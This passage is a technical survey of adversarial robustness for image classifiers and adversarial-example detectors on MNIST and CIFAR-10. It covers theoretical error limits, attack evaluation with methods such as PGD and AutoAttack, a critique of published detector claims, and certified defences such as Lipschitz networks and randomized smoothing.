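Bhagoji and colleagues did so for two classes at a time. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, the digits 3 and 7 on MNIST and cats and horses on CIFAR-10. They calculated the distance between each of the four million pairs of images from opposite classes and marked a pair as conflicting if that distance was at most twice the classifier's budget. They then used an algorithm to match every image in one class to an image in the other, with as many conflicting pairs as possible.

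This is a case of optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Here, matching two images costs 0 if they conflict and 1 if they don't. With C as the average cost of the best matching, the lowest possible error of any classifier is

$$L^*=\frac{1-C}{2}.$$

If 1,200 of the 2,000 matched pairs conflict, C is 0.4 and any classifier makes at least 1,200 mistakes on the 4,000 images, an error of at least 30%. With two classes, some classifier attains this limit. Bhagoji and colleagues found that an attacker needs a much larger l2 budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing.

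With three or more classes, knowing which pairs of images conflict is not always enough to determine how robust a classifier can be. If three images from different classes all conflict with one another, a deterministic classifier can be robust on only one of them. A randomized classifier can do better if no single point lies within the budget of all three, because it can then be right half the time on each. If there is such a point, the probabilities of a correct answer there for the three images add up to at most 1.

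Dai and colleagues write these restrictions as a linear program. For each image v, let q_v be the probability that the classifier is right at the worst point within the budget, and p_v the weight of the image in the dataset. The best possible robust accuracy is

$$\max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_v\geq 0,\quad \sum_{v\in e}q_v\leq 1 \ \text{ for every conflict } e,$$

where a conflict is any set of images from different classes whose neighbourhoods share a point. A single image counts as a conflict of size one, which keeps each probability at or below 1. Because the program allows random answers, its error is a lower limit for ordinary classifiers, and so for ordinary detectors at twice the budget.

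The program was solved exactly for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7. The table gives the lowest possible error, with the matching detector budget added.

| Classifier budget (l2) | Detector budget (l2) | Whole training set | 1,000 training images per digit | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 5 | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 11.0% | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| 3.5 | 7 | 25.9% | 22.8% | 21.8% |
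| 4 | 8 | not given | 40.8% | 39.9% |

The limit rises steeply once the detector's budget passes 5. It is also higher for the whole training set than for 1,000 images per digit, because a larger collection contains closer neighbours. A limit computed on a finite dataset therefore tends to understate the unavoidable error on all the digits people might write.

Ma and colleagues' LID detector comes close to this limit. Its rates imply at least 99% robust accuracy with detection at a budget of 4.2, or at most 1% error. On these three digits alone, the unavoidable error on the training set is 0.45% at a budget of 4 and 2.6% at 5. If Ma and colleagues used the 0–1 scale, their result is just possible, but the detector would have to be nearly optimal.

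With all ten classes, the full program is too large to solve because a conflict can involve up to ten images. Dai and colleagues found a lower limit on the error by keeping only conflicts of up to two, three or four images. They found an upper limit using a generalised Caro–Wei theorem, which guarantees a conflict-free subset of a certain size. The two limits nearly coincide at small budgets. The upper limit starts to rise sharply at classifier budgets of 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, which correspond to detector budgets of 6 and 9.

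Larger conflicts added little. On CIFAR-10 at a classifier budget of 3, there were about 3 million conflicts among three images and 10 million among four, but including them didn't change the lower limit. This is probably because, as in the example of the odd 1, a few images close to many others can create millions of conflicts, and a classifier can avoid those conflicts by accepting errors on those few images.

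*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends these limits from counting errors to other loss functions, including cross-entropy, which most networks minimise in training. Cross-entropy is −log q when the classifier gives the true label probability q. If two equally common images conflict, the expected error is the same whether the classifier chooses one image's label with certainty or gives each label a probability of one half. The even split has a cross-entropy of log 2, or about 0.69, per image, while choosing one label with certainty makes the average infinite, because the other image's true label gets a probability of zero.

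They tested this on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, with 50 images of each. In l2 the lowest possible loss rose fairly smoothly with the budget, while in l∞ it rose in steps, because many distances between digits cluster around the same values. As in the earlier work, restricting the number of classes in a conflict mattered little at small budgets. These limits on loss help judge a network's training loss, but they don't lower the cap on robust accuracy, which depends only on errors.

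### The MNIST budget of 8.9

Tramèr writes that an attack with a budget of 8.9 can "trivially reduce the detector's accuracy to chance", because the budget is much larger than the average distance to another class. The average doesn't prove this, for the reasons above, but the computed limits nearly prove it if the budget of 8.9 is for pixel values between 0 and 1.

At a slightly smaller detector budget of 8, the unavoidable error on test images of 1, 4 and 7 is 39.9%. Nearly all of that error comes from conflicts between two images, so pairs among these digits cover about 80% of the images. The program may divide an image between several partners, but both formulas still hold. These digits make up about 30% of the test set, so the pairs cover roughly 24% of all test digits. JTLA's claim would be impossible if they covered 47%.

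The missing 23% amounts to about a third of the images of the other seven digits. The average distance from those digits to the nearest image of another class ranges from 5.15 for 9 to 7.07 for 0, well within the budget of 8.9. The claim could be true only if two thirds of their images had no available partner, which seems very unlikely given these distances and the many 9s with close neighbours among the 4s and 7s. Running a matching algorithm on the 10,000 test digits would settle the question.

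If the pairing is complete, the detector's robust accuracy with detection can be at most 21%, which is its clean risk. That is close enough to the 10% accuracy of random guessing to justify most of Tramèr's remark.

The false-negative rate of at most 5% could still be accurate for the attack that Raghuram and colleagues ran, but they did not try submitting a different digit. At this budget, searching the training set for a nearby digit of another class would have been a stronger attack. JTLA accepts at least 80% of clean images, so it would usually accept the first such digit submitted.

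This argument fails if preprocessing inflated the norms, because the budget is then only about 2.7 on the 0–1 scale, less than the smallest distance between a test digit and a training digit of another class (2.78). The attacker could then not replace any test digit with a training digit of another class, and class separation would place practically no limit on the detector's performance. Because the scale is unknown, we can conclude that the claim is almost certainly false for a budget of 8.9 on the 0–1 scale, but not that it is false for the paper's actual budget.

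### When people would change their answer

If an attacker replaces a 4 with a natural 9, the definition of robustness still uses the original label, 4. A detector that calls the new image a 9 therefore makes an error, even though anyone looking at it would also call it a 9. When the budget is large enough to allow this substitution, a model can only count as robust by giving answers that people would consider wrong.

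Digits can become ambiguous to people at distances shorter than those in the table. An attacker can turn a handwritten 4 with an open top into a 9 just by closing the gap. A bar six pixels long and two pixels thick changes 12 pixels from blank to full ink, an l2 distance of √12, or about 3.5. At half strength, the bar adds a distance of about 1.7, and the digit could be read as a 4 or a 9. These are rough figures for one imagined 4, but they suggest that some digits become ambiguous at an l2 distance of 2 to 3.

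A short stroke can turn a 4 into a 9. The nearest 9 in the dataset will usually be further from the original 4 than the altered image is, because someone else wrote it, and differences in slant and thickness add to the distance. Distances between images in a dataset therefore give only an upper limit on the smallest change that turns one digit into another. Dai and colleagues found the highest unavoidable errors between 4 and 9 and between 7 and 9, and a short stroke can also turn one digit into the other in both pairs.

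Length alone doesn't determine what people see. If the attacker spreads the same length of 3.5 evenly over all 784 pixels, each pixel changes by about an eighth of its range, and the digit looks slightly greyer but remains easy to read. A budget has to account for the worst direction, because even at a distance where most perturbations are harmless, a few can change the digit itself.

### CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4

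The case against the CIFAR-10 claim is much weaker. For every class, the average distance to the nearest photograph of another class is more than twice the budget of 4 on the 0–1 scale. Deer have the lowest average, at 8.22, followed by birds and frogs, and Dai and colleagues found that pairs among these three classes also have the highest unavoidable errors. A few substitutions are still possible, because the budget exceeds the smallest distance between differently labelled training photographs, 2.83.

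At the corresponding classifier budget of 2, they put the lowest possible error on CIFAR-10 at zero. It can't be exactly zero if two training photographs from different classes are only 2.83 apart, but a handful of such pairs among 50,000 photographs is too few to show in the result. JTLA's claim of 56% would be impossible only if such pairs covered more than 69% of the test photographs, and at this budget they cover almost none. If preprocessing inflated the norms here too, the true budget is about 1, well below every distance measured between classes.

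A perturbation might still change people's answers for some photographs that have no natural neighbour within a distance of 4. The budget lets an attacker change every colour value in a ten-by-ten patch by almost a quarter of its range. That may be enough to obscure what distinguishes a small, blurry cat from a dog, but it is hardly enough to make a frog look like a ship. Changed answers would have to be very common to bring the cap near 56%.

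The distance between classes therefore does not rule out JTLA's CIFAR-10 claim on either pixel scale. It also does not rule out Feinman and colleagues' claim at a budget of 2.7, which is less than the smallest distance between differently labelled training photographs. The photographs are far enough apart for a robust detector to exist, so if these claims are wrong, it is because these particular detectors are not robust enough.

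## Whether detector claims exceed adversarially trained classifiers

Whether anyone can train a network to use the space between classes is a separate question. Researchers have far more experience training classifiers to do this than detectors, and nearly all of the best robust classifiers come from adversarial training.

### Training on the worst point

An ordinary network learns by adjusting its parameters θ to lower its average loss on the training images. In adversarial training, the developer lowers the loss at the worst point within the budget instead:

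$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\right].$$

The attacker solves the maximization and the trainer solves the minimization. The expression is the robust risk with the count of errors replaced by a smooth loss ℓ, usually cross-entropy, so that gradient methods can optimize it.

Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a deep network, so the developer alternates between approximating each one. For each batch of images, the developer uses PGD to search for perturbations that raise the loss, then updates θ once on the perturbed images with their original labels. The CIFAR-10 experiments in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) use ten PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Each step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes roughly eleven times as long.

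TRADES, a variant from 2019, splits the loss into a part for accuracy and a part for stability:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the network's class probabilities change when the attacker perturbs the image. A larger β makes the network more stable but usually less accurate on clean images.

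PGD may miss the worst point, so a network can lower its training loss by making PGD fail without becoming robust. Testers therefore need attacks other than the one used in training. Robustness also depends on the training budget, since a network trained against perturbations of length 0.5 was not trained on perturbations of length 2.

Adversarial training is also prone to robust overfitting. Accuracy on attacked test images peaks soon after the developer first lowers the learning rate, then falls as training continues, even though accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Developers can limit this by stopping early or training on more images, and most of the progress described below came from using more images.

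Robustness also reduces accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust classifiers with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower for robust classifiers trained for the l∞ benchmark and 3.5 points lower for those trained for the l2 benchmark. Detectors have a similar drawback when they flag clean images as adversarial.

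### Making the figures comparable

Early robustness figures depended heavily on who ran the attack. For example, in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2020), Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 network with ordinary PGD at 8/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 90.2%. When they divided all of its class scores by a million, which changes none of its labels, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9%. A larger step size reduced it to 2.5%.

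The network was not actually robust. Its scores were so far apart that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss became too small for the computer to represent, so PGD had no gradient to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Croce and Hein's own attack, FAB, avoids the problem. It treats the network as approximately linear around the current image and estimates the distance to the boundary between the true class c and another class l as

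$$\frac{|f_l(x)-f_c(x)|}{\|\nabla f_l(x)-\nabla f_c(x)\|_q},$$

where q is 2 for l2 attacks and 1 for l∞ attacks. Multiplying every score by a constant changes the top and bottom equally, so the estimate stays the same. FAB steps to the nearest estimated boundary while staying close to the original image. Once it has crossed, it moves part of the way back and tries again, looking for a shorter perturbation. On the network above it left an accuracy of 0.3%.

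Because FAB searches for the smallest perturbation, a single run estimates robust accuracy at every budget. This is useful for checking detectors, because their halved budgets rarely match the standard ones.

FAB is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the other three as APGD on an untargeted loss, a targeted APGD whose loss is insensitive to the scale of the scores, and Square, a random search that needs only the network's outputs. Combining the attacks can lower accuracy further than any one of them does alone. In the same paper, the four together left one face-recognition network with 0% accuracy, while Square alone left 88.8%, FAB left 16.9% and each version of APGD left 0.9%.

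AutoAttack runs with fixed settings, so two groups testing the same network should get nearly the same robust accuracy. In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues exclude models that have random outputs, lack useful gradients, or run an optimisation loop when classifying an image. They accept stronger attacks from other researchers and aim to show the best available estimate of each model's robust accuracy.

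The leaderboard's rule against optimisation loops would exclude the slow classifier in Tramèr's proof, so the leaderboard shows only what fast classifiers have achieved. The gap between their results and the robustness implied by a detector's claim is how much the slow search would have to add.

AutoAttack could still miss adversarial examples, but there is some evidence that it misses few on these models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that BETA, an attack it describes, matches AutoAttack on leading RobustBench entries.

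### Carrying out the check

With a published detector in hand, the comparison takes four steps:

1. Add the detector's FPR, its FNR and the classifier's clean error, and subtract the sum from 100% to get robust accuracy with detection.
2. Halve the perturbation budget.
3. Find the most robust classifier at the halved budget, in the same norm and with comparable training data.
4. Compare the two accuracies.

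Training data matters in the third step because the construction needs none beyond what the detector used. A classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of additional photographs would therefore be too demanding a standard. A claim that a detector beats even that classifier is even more surprising.

JTLA on CIFAR-10 has a clean error of 5%, an FNR of at most 19% and an FPR of at most 20%, which gives

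$$100\%-(5\%+19\%+20\%)=56\%$$

at an l2 budget of 4. The corresponding classifier would be right on at least 56% of photographs at a budget of 2. The best one that Tramèr knew of in 2022 managed 10%.

On MNIST, the same calculation gives at least 74% at a budget of 8.9. The implied classifier would need to reach 74% at half that budget, 4.45, where Tramèr's comparison classifier scored 0%.

These gaps are very large, but they depend on the pixel scale, which the JTLA paper doesn't state. If preprocessing inflated the CIFAR-10 norms about fourfold, the budget of 4 is about 1, and the classifier needs to be robust only at 0.5. A classifier trained without external photographs had reached 80.4% at 0.5 by 2021, so a claim of 56% would be unremarkable. The MNIST budget would shrink to about 2.7, or 1.4 after halving. Tramèr's MNIST classifier scores 72% at 2.1, so it would score at least 72%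 at 1.4, which is close to or above JTLA's 74%.

The check makes JTLA's claims look implausible only if JTLA's norms refer to pixels between 0 and 1. If they refer to a pixel scale on which the perturbations are smaller, the claims would no longer imply a breakthrough, though they could still be false.

### Eleven published claims

The 14 detectors in Tramèr's survey cover MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. He chose papers whose results he could convert, so the sample is weak evidence of how common implausible claims are among detector papers. Besides those described earlier, the MNIST and CIFAR-10 rows include detectors by Grosse and colleagues (2017), Ma and Liu (2019), Li and colleagues (2019), Miller and colleagues (2019) and Yin and colleagues (2020).

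| Dataset | Detector | Norm and budget ε | Detector's accuracy at ε | Classifier's accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grosse and colleagues | l∞, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| MNIST | Ma and colleagues | l2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| MNIST | Raghuram and colleagues (JTLA) | l2, 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yin and colleagues | l2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feinman and colleagues | l2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
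| CIFAR-10 | Miller and colleagues | l2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Raghuram and colleagues (JTLA) | l2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ma and Liu | l∞, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Roth and colleagues | l∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee and colleagues | l∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues | l∞, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

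Ten of the eleven claims exceed the robustness of the adversarially trained classifier. The exception is Roth's noise test, which falls 13 points short. Across all three datasets, 12 of the 14 detectors have a claim above that baseline. The other exception is an ImageNet detector by Jha and colleagues.

Grosse's detector is only four points ahead of adversarially trained classifiers and Feinman's is seven, gaps that a somewhat better classifier could close. Miller's is 45 points ahead. Accepting its rates means accepting that a search around each rejected image could raise robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45 from 30% to 75%.

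Tramèr attacked each classifier with a single method. For MNIST, he used Square on a TRADES network for l∞ and PGD on a network by Tramèr and Boneh (2019) for l2. For CIFAR-10, he used the cross-entropy version of APGD on classifiers by Rebuffi and colleagues (2021). The full AutoAttack might have lowered some of the classifiers' robustness figures, which would make the detectors' claims look even less plausible.

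The MNIST l2 figures are the most doubtful, since PGD can be a weak attack there. Croce and Hein compared l2 attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets each. Average robust accuracy was 44.9% under PGD with 100 random restarts and 35.6% under FAB. In one case, robust accuracy was 64.8 points higher under PGD than under the best attack. They cite gradient masking in an MNIST network trained against l∞ attacks as a known cause of such failures.

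The CIFAR-10 l2 baselines may be too low at large budgets. RobustBench lists the l2 classifiers by Rebuffi and colleagues for perturbations of size 0.5, but Tramèr tested one at sizes up to 2. A network trained for the larger budget would probably score above 10%, with somewhat lower clean accuracy. It would still need to gain 46 points to match JTLA's converted claim on the 0–1 scale.

A more basic weakness of the detectors' figures is that, as Tramèr notes, the vast majority of these papers test only fixed attacks, which are not adapted to the detector. The JTLA paper does use an adaptive attack, but Tramèr considers it highly unlikely that this attack came close to the worst case.

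### What has made classifiers better

Classifiers have improved since Tramèr's survey, so some of the older claims may now be less surprising. The table shows the RobustBench results that Croce and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at an l2 budget of 0.5. In a WideResNet's name, the first number is its depth in layers and the second is its width. PreActResNet-18 is a much smaller network.

| Training images | Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
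|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | WideResNet-70-16 | 2020 | 90.90% | 74.50% |
| With external photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 2020 | 94.74% | 80.53% |
| With external photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 2021 | 95.74% | 82.32% |
| With synthetic images | PreActResNet-18 | 2021 | 90.33% | 75.86% |
| With synthetic images | WideResNet-28-10 | 2021 | 91.79% | 78.80% |
| With synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 2021 | 92.41% | 80.42% |
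| With better synthetic images | WideResNet-28-10 | 2023 | 95.16% | 83.68% |
| With better synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% |

The two 2020 entries come from the same paper and use the same network design, so the difference between them, about 6 points, is a fairly clean estimate of what external photographs add.

Adding synthetic training images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10 helped by a similar amount. Better generators later raised robust accuracy by another 4.6 points for the larger WideResNet and 4.9 points for the smaller one. These classifiers were trained on no photographs from outside CIFAR-10, so they are a reasonable standard for detectors trained on CIFAR-10 alone, although the classifiers use far more computation.

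Network size matters less. In the 2021 results with synthetic images, going from PreActResNet-18 to the largest network added 4.6 points, but going from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 added only 1.6. With the better images of 2023, going from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 added 1.3.

The contrast is sharper in the l∞ results at 8/255. Without additional images, a WideResNet-34-20 from 2020 scored 56.8% and a larger WideResNet-70-16 from the same paper scored 57.1%. Adding external photographs to the larger network's training data raised its score to 65.9%. Increasing the network's size without adding images therefore helped little, which fits Tramèr's view that data limits robustness more than computing power does.

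Sources disagree about the current l2 record. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a way to modify adversarially trained networks by removing small deviations of internal features from their averages. Bunzel ranks one such network first, with a robust accuracy of 87.28% against perturbations with an l2 size of 0.5, whereas Croce and colleagues rank the same network second, at 84.33%. The lower figure probably comes from a stronger attack, since removing small deviations can also suppress the gradients that standard attacks follow.

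Bunzel notes that the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024, but work on the l∞ problem has continued. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaced the last layer of the leading network with a rule based on distances to class averages. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%.

Wang measured this on a quarter of the test set with a purpose-built attack. The class averages also depend partly on the other images in the same batch, so the same image can get different labels in different batches. This makes the result hard to compare with those on the leaderboard, but even as reported, the gain over the 2024 record is small.

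### The old claims against newer classifiers

RobustBench has no MNIST leaderboard and no results for l2 budgets above 0.5, so it lacks new figures for some rows of the survey. Most of the CIFAR-10 comparisons are still possible, because a classifier's robust accuracy never rises as the budget grows and never exceeds its clean accuracy.

Yin's claim of at least 90% exceeds the score of every classifier on the leaderboard, even with its l2 budget halved to 0.85. The best classifier scores 85% at a budget of 0.5, or 87% if one accepts the higher figure for MeanSparse, and it cannot score higher at 0.85.

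Lee's and Li's claims fail in the same way. Lee's implies 81% robust accuracy at 10/255 and Li's implies 80% at 13/255, but the highest accuracy reported above at the easier budget of 8/255 is about 77%, even counting a model with random outputs. Ma and Liu's claim implies 96% at 2/255, but no robust CIFAR-10 classifier on the leaderboard exceeds 95.7% accuracy even on clean images.

We can make a rough estimate for the other three l2 claims. If Tramèr tested the largest of the 2021 networks trained on synthetic images, that network's accuracy falls from 80.4% at a budget of 0.5 to 66% at 0.85, 36% at 1.35, 30% at 1.45 and 10% at 2. The 2023 network is as accurate at 0.5 as the older one was at somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4. If it keeps this advantage of 0.1 to 0.2 at every budget, reading the older network's results at budgets smaller by that amount gives the estimates below.

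| Detector | Halved budget | Implied accuracy | Newer classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | l2, 0.85 | at least 90% | at most 87% |
| Feinman and colleagues | l2, 1.35 | at least 43% | about 43–48% (estimate) |
| Miller and colleagues | l2, 1.45 | at least 75% | about 37–42% (estimate) |
| JTLA, if pixels run from 0 to 1 | l2, 2.0 | at least 56% | about 14–17% (estimate) |
| Ma and Liu | l∞, 2/255 | at least 96% | at most 95.7% |
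| Roth and colleagues | l∞, 4/255 | at least 66% | at least 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | l∞, 10/255 | at least 81% | at most 77% |
| Li and colleagues | l∞, 13/255 | at least 80% | at most 77% |

Feinman's claimed robustness is now roughly equal to what classifiers can probably achieve. Miller's and JTLA's claims exceed what classifiers can achieve unless the estimates are very wrong, though a network trained specifically for large l2 perturbations could narrow both gaps.

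The limits for Lee and Li also favor the detectors, because they use accuracies at 8/255 for larger attacks, 10/255 for Lee and 13/255 for Li. Even after halving, Li's budget is more than one and a half times the benchmark's. The 2021 classifier's accuracy fell 15 points between 10/255 and 13/255 alone.

On MNIST, the comparison still relies on the classifiers in Tramèr's survey. Grosse's four-point lead is small enough that better classifier training might close it. Ma's detector implies 99% robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 2.1, compared with 72% for the classifier. The classes are just far enough apart for 99% to be possible, so the 27-point gap reflects a shortfall in training, at least for the classifier that Tramèr tested.

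### Detectors that stay below the baseline

*Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti, 2021) reported its results in the form Tramèr had asked for, soon after he first circulated the argument. It uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it as a member of a given class. If a classifier labels an attacked photograph of a cat as "dog", the autoencoder reconstructs it as a dog. The reconstruction should differ from the input more than usual, so the detector rejects inputs with a large difference.

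They add the FPR, the FNR and the clean error at each threshold and report the smallest sum. For PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the sum is 0.59, so robust accuracy with detection is at least 41%. Classifiers reach 79% at half that budget, 4/255, so the claim easily passes the check. On MNIST, PGD at an l∞ budget of 0.1 gives at least 84%. This is also below the 94% that a classifier reaches at 0.25, which is five times the halved budget of 0.05.

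Kalaria and colleagues choose the best threshold separately for each attack, which inflates these figures because a working detector needs one threshold for all attacks. But they compute detection rates only on attacks that fooled the classifier. Some of their attacks often failed to fool it, so the figures understate how well the classifier and detector together resist those attacks.

For a simple l2 attack of length 1 on CIFAR-10, the reported risk is 0.79. Under the same attack, the classifier alone mislabels only 34.2% of images, so a detector that rejected nothing would have a risk of about 0.34. The sum of error rates is still a valid upper limit on the risk, but it is very loose here.

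The attacker in these tests knows the classifier but nothing about the detector. Kalaria and colleagues also tried an attack that optimises against both, but they report those results as detection curves and success rates, without a converted risk.

More recent detectors also stay below the baseline when tested with attacks aimed at them. The detector by Chen and colleagues scores 57.1% at 8/255 and 21.9% at 16/255, while adversarially trained classifiers score well above this at half those budgets.

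The 2026 verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far has a converted accuracy of at least 30.2% at 8/255. Its true accuracy can't be much above 42%, because over 96% of their attacks fooled the classifier and the verifier accepted 57.2% of those. Both figures are far below the 79% that a classifier reached at 4/255 in 2021. At an l2 budget of 3.0, the verifier's three error rates total more than 100%, so they imply nothing about a classifier's accuracy at 1.5.

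Vashagh and Razavi-Far used ResNet-18 and no additional images, so a fairer comparison for the verifier is with classifiers of about that size trained only on CIFAR-10. RobustBench has several adversarially trained classifiers that fit this description, and they score between 43% and 52% at the full 8/255 without rejecting any inputs.

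## Whether certified classifiers and detectors bear out the factor of two

The comparison with adversarially trained classifiers uses figures measured with attacks, so a better attack could lower any of them. No attack can lower a certified accuracy, so certified models offer another test of whether detection at ε is about as hard as classification at ε/2. But certified accuracy depends on what researchers can prove about a network as well as on how robust it is.

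Most certificates for l2 perturbations come from either limiting how fast the network's outputs can change as the image changes or taking a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the image.

### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A network f is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance:

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2\leq L\,\|x-x'\|_2.$$

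Suppose the network gives each class a score and outputs the class with the highest one. Its margin q(x) is the lead of the winning class over the runner-up. A perturbation δ moves the list of scores by at most L‖δ‖₂. The lead can shrink by at most √2 times as much, which happens when the attacker lowers the winner's score and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The label is therefore safe against every perturbation shorter than

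$$r(x)=\frac{q(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With L = 1 and a lead of 1, the certified radius is about 0.71. Computing it takes one pass through the network, and the guarantee is deterministic.

A small L is hard to find. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) explain in *LipNeXt* that multiplying the layers' limits gives a valid limit for the whole network, but often a very loose one. Ten layers that can each double a distance give L = 1,024, even if no perturbation is stretched by all ten. A lead of 1 would then certify a radius of only 0.0007.

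Designers avoid this by building layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. LipNeXt adjusts such matrices directly during training and replaces convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with shifts. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges can preserve all distances only if it shifts its input, possibly reversing its sign as well.

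Earlier Lipschitz networks fit even small datasets poorly and gained little from extra size. LipNeXt kept improving up to one or two billion parameters. It has higher clean and certified accuracy than they do on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it improved certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8 percentage points.

### Taking a vote under noise

Randomized smoothing works with any network. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If the winning class gets a share p_A of the votes, this smoothed classifier keeps its label within a distance of

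$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a 90% share certifies a radius of 0.64 and a 99% share certifies 1.16.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The winning class loses votes fastest if the network's decision boundary is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. Even then, it has half the votes after a move of length R.

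Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so testers estimate a lower limit from samples. A tight limit takes 10,000 to 100,000 passes through the network per image, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). Because the limit is estimated, the certificate holds only with high probability. At 99.9% confidence, up to about ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average.

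The number of samples also caps the radius. If all n votes agree, the lower limit on p_A at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 votes this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. The largest radius that can be certified is therefore about 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.9 at σ = 0.5. Stronger noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to recognise. The network usually has to train on noisy images too, which can lower its accuracy on clean images.

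Lin and colleagues avoid most of the passes by approximating the network near each image with a linear function. This gives them an approximate distribution of the network's outputs, which they sample instead of running the network again. They report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 with nearly a tenth of the computation. They argue that the certificates remain valid, but the confidence limit accounts only for sampling error. If the approximation overstates p_A, more samples won't correct it, so these certificates are less secure than those of ordinary smoothing.

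### Rejecting what the classifier cannot certify

A certified classifier becomes a detector if it rejects every input whose certified radius is below ε/2. This speeds up Tramèr's construction of a detector from a classifier by replacing the search with the certificate.

The midpoint argument behind that construction still applies, so the detector's robust accuracy with detection at ε is at least the classifier's certified accuracy at ε/2. The detector's clean accuracy equals that certified accuracy, which can be very low because the detector also rejects safe images that the method fails to certify.

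### A match on CIFAR-10

Tramèr compared a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and co-authors (2021) with a certified classifier by Zhang and co-authors (2020). Both certify robustness to l∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10.

| Detector budget | Certified detector | Classifier budget | Certified classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

In both cases, the detector comes within two points of the classifier when the classifier faces half the detector's budget. Tramèr takes this as further support for the view that classification is about twice as hard as detection with current techniques, in the sense that a detector can cover about twice the budget.

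The results match the factor of two less closely when measured in distance. The classifier's accuracy falls only six points when its perturbation budget doubles from 4/255 to 8/255. If accuracy falls linearly between those budgets, it reaches 37% at about 5.3/255. The detector has the same accuracy at 8/255, a budget only 1.5 times as large.

The 2020 classifier can also be converted into a detector by rejecting every input it cannot certify at 4/255. This detector scores 39% at 8/255, two percentage points more than the purpose-built detector. Tramèr calls the implied detector inefficient, but this one can run using an existing certification method, because the 39% includes only images which that method has certified. The purpose-built detector could still be more useful if it accepts more clean images, since the converted one labels only 39% of them correctly.

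The theorem's other direction, from detector to classifier, is less informative about certified models than about models tested by attack. With unlimited time, anyone can certify a robust classifier by checking every point within the budget. The best classifier of 2021 withstood attacks on 79% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255. If the attacks missed nothing, exhaustive checking would certify all 79%, about twice what the 2020 classifier certified.

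A certified detector that scored 60% at 8/255 would therefore imply a slow classifier with 60% certified accuracy at 4/255, which would not be surprising. The theorem doesn't explain why the published detector reached only 37%. Perhaps current proof methods lose about as much certified accuracy on detectors as on classifiers, but one pair of models compared at two budgets is weak evidence for that.

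### Certificates at the halved budgets

For l2, the widest range of certified accuracies comes from HyCAS, which Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*. HyCAS combines layers that limit distances with random noise inside the network. The table gives the paper's certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for HyCAS and ordinary smoothing, using the better of two noise levels at each radius.

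| l2 radius | HyCAS | Ordinary smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70.1% | 60.2% |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 43.4% |
| 0.75 | 44.3% | 32.4% |
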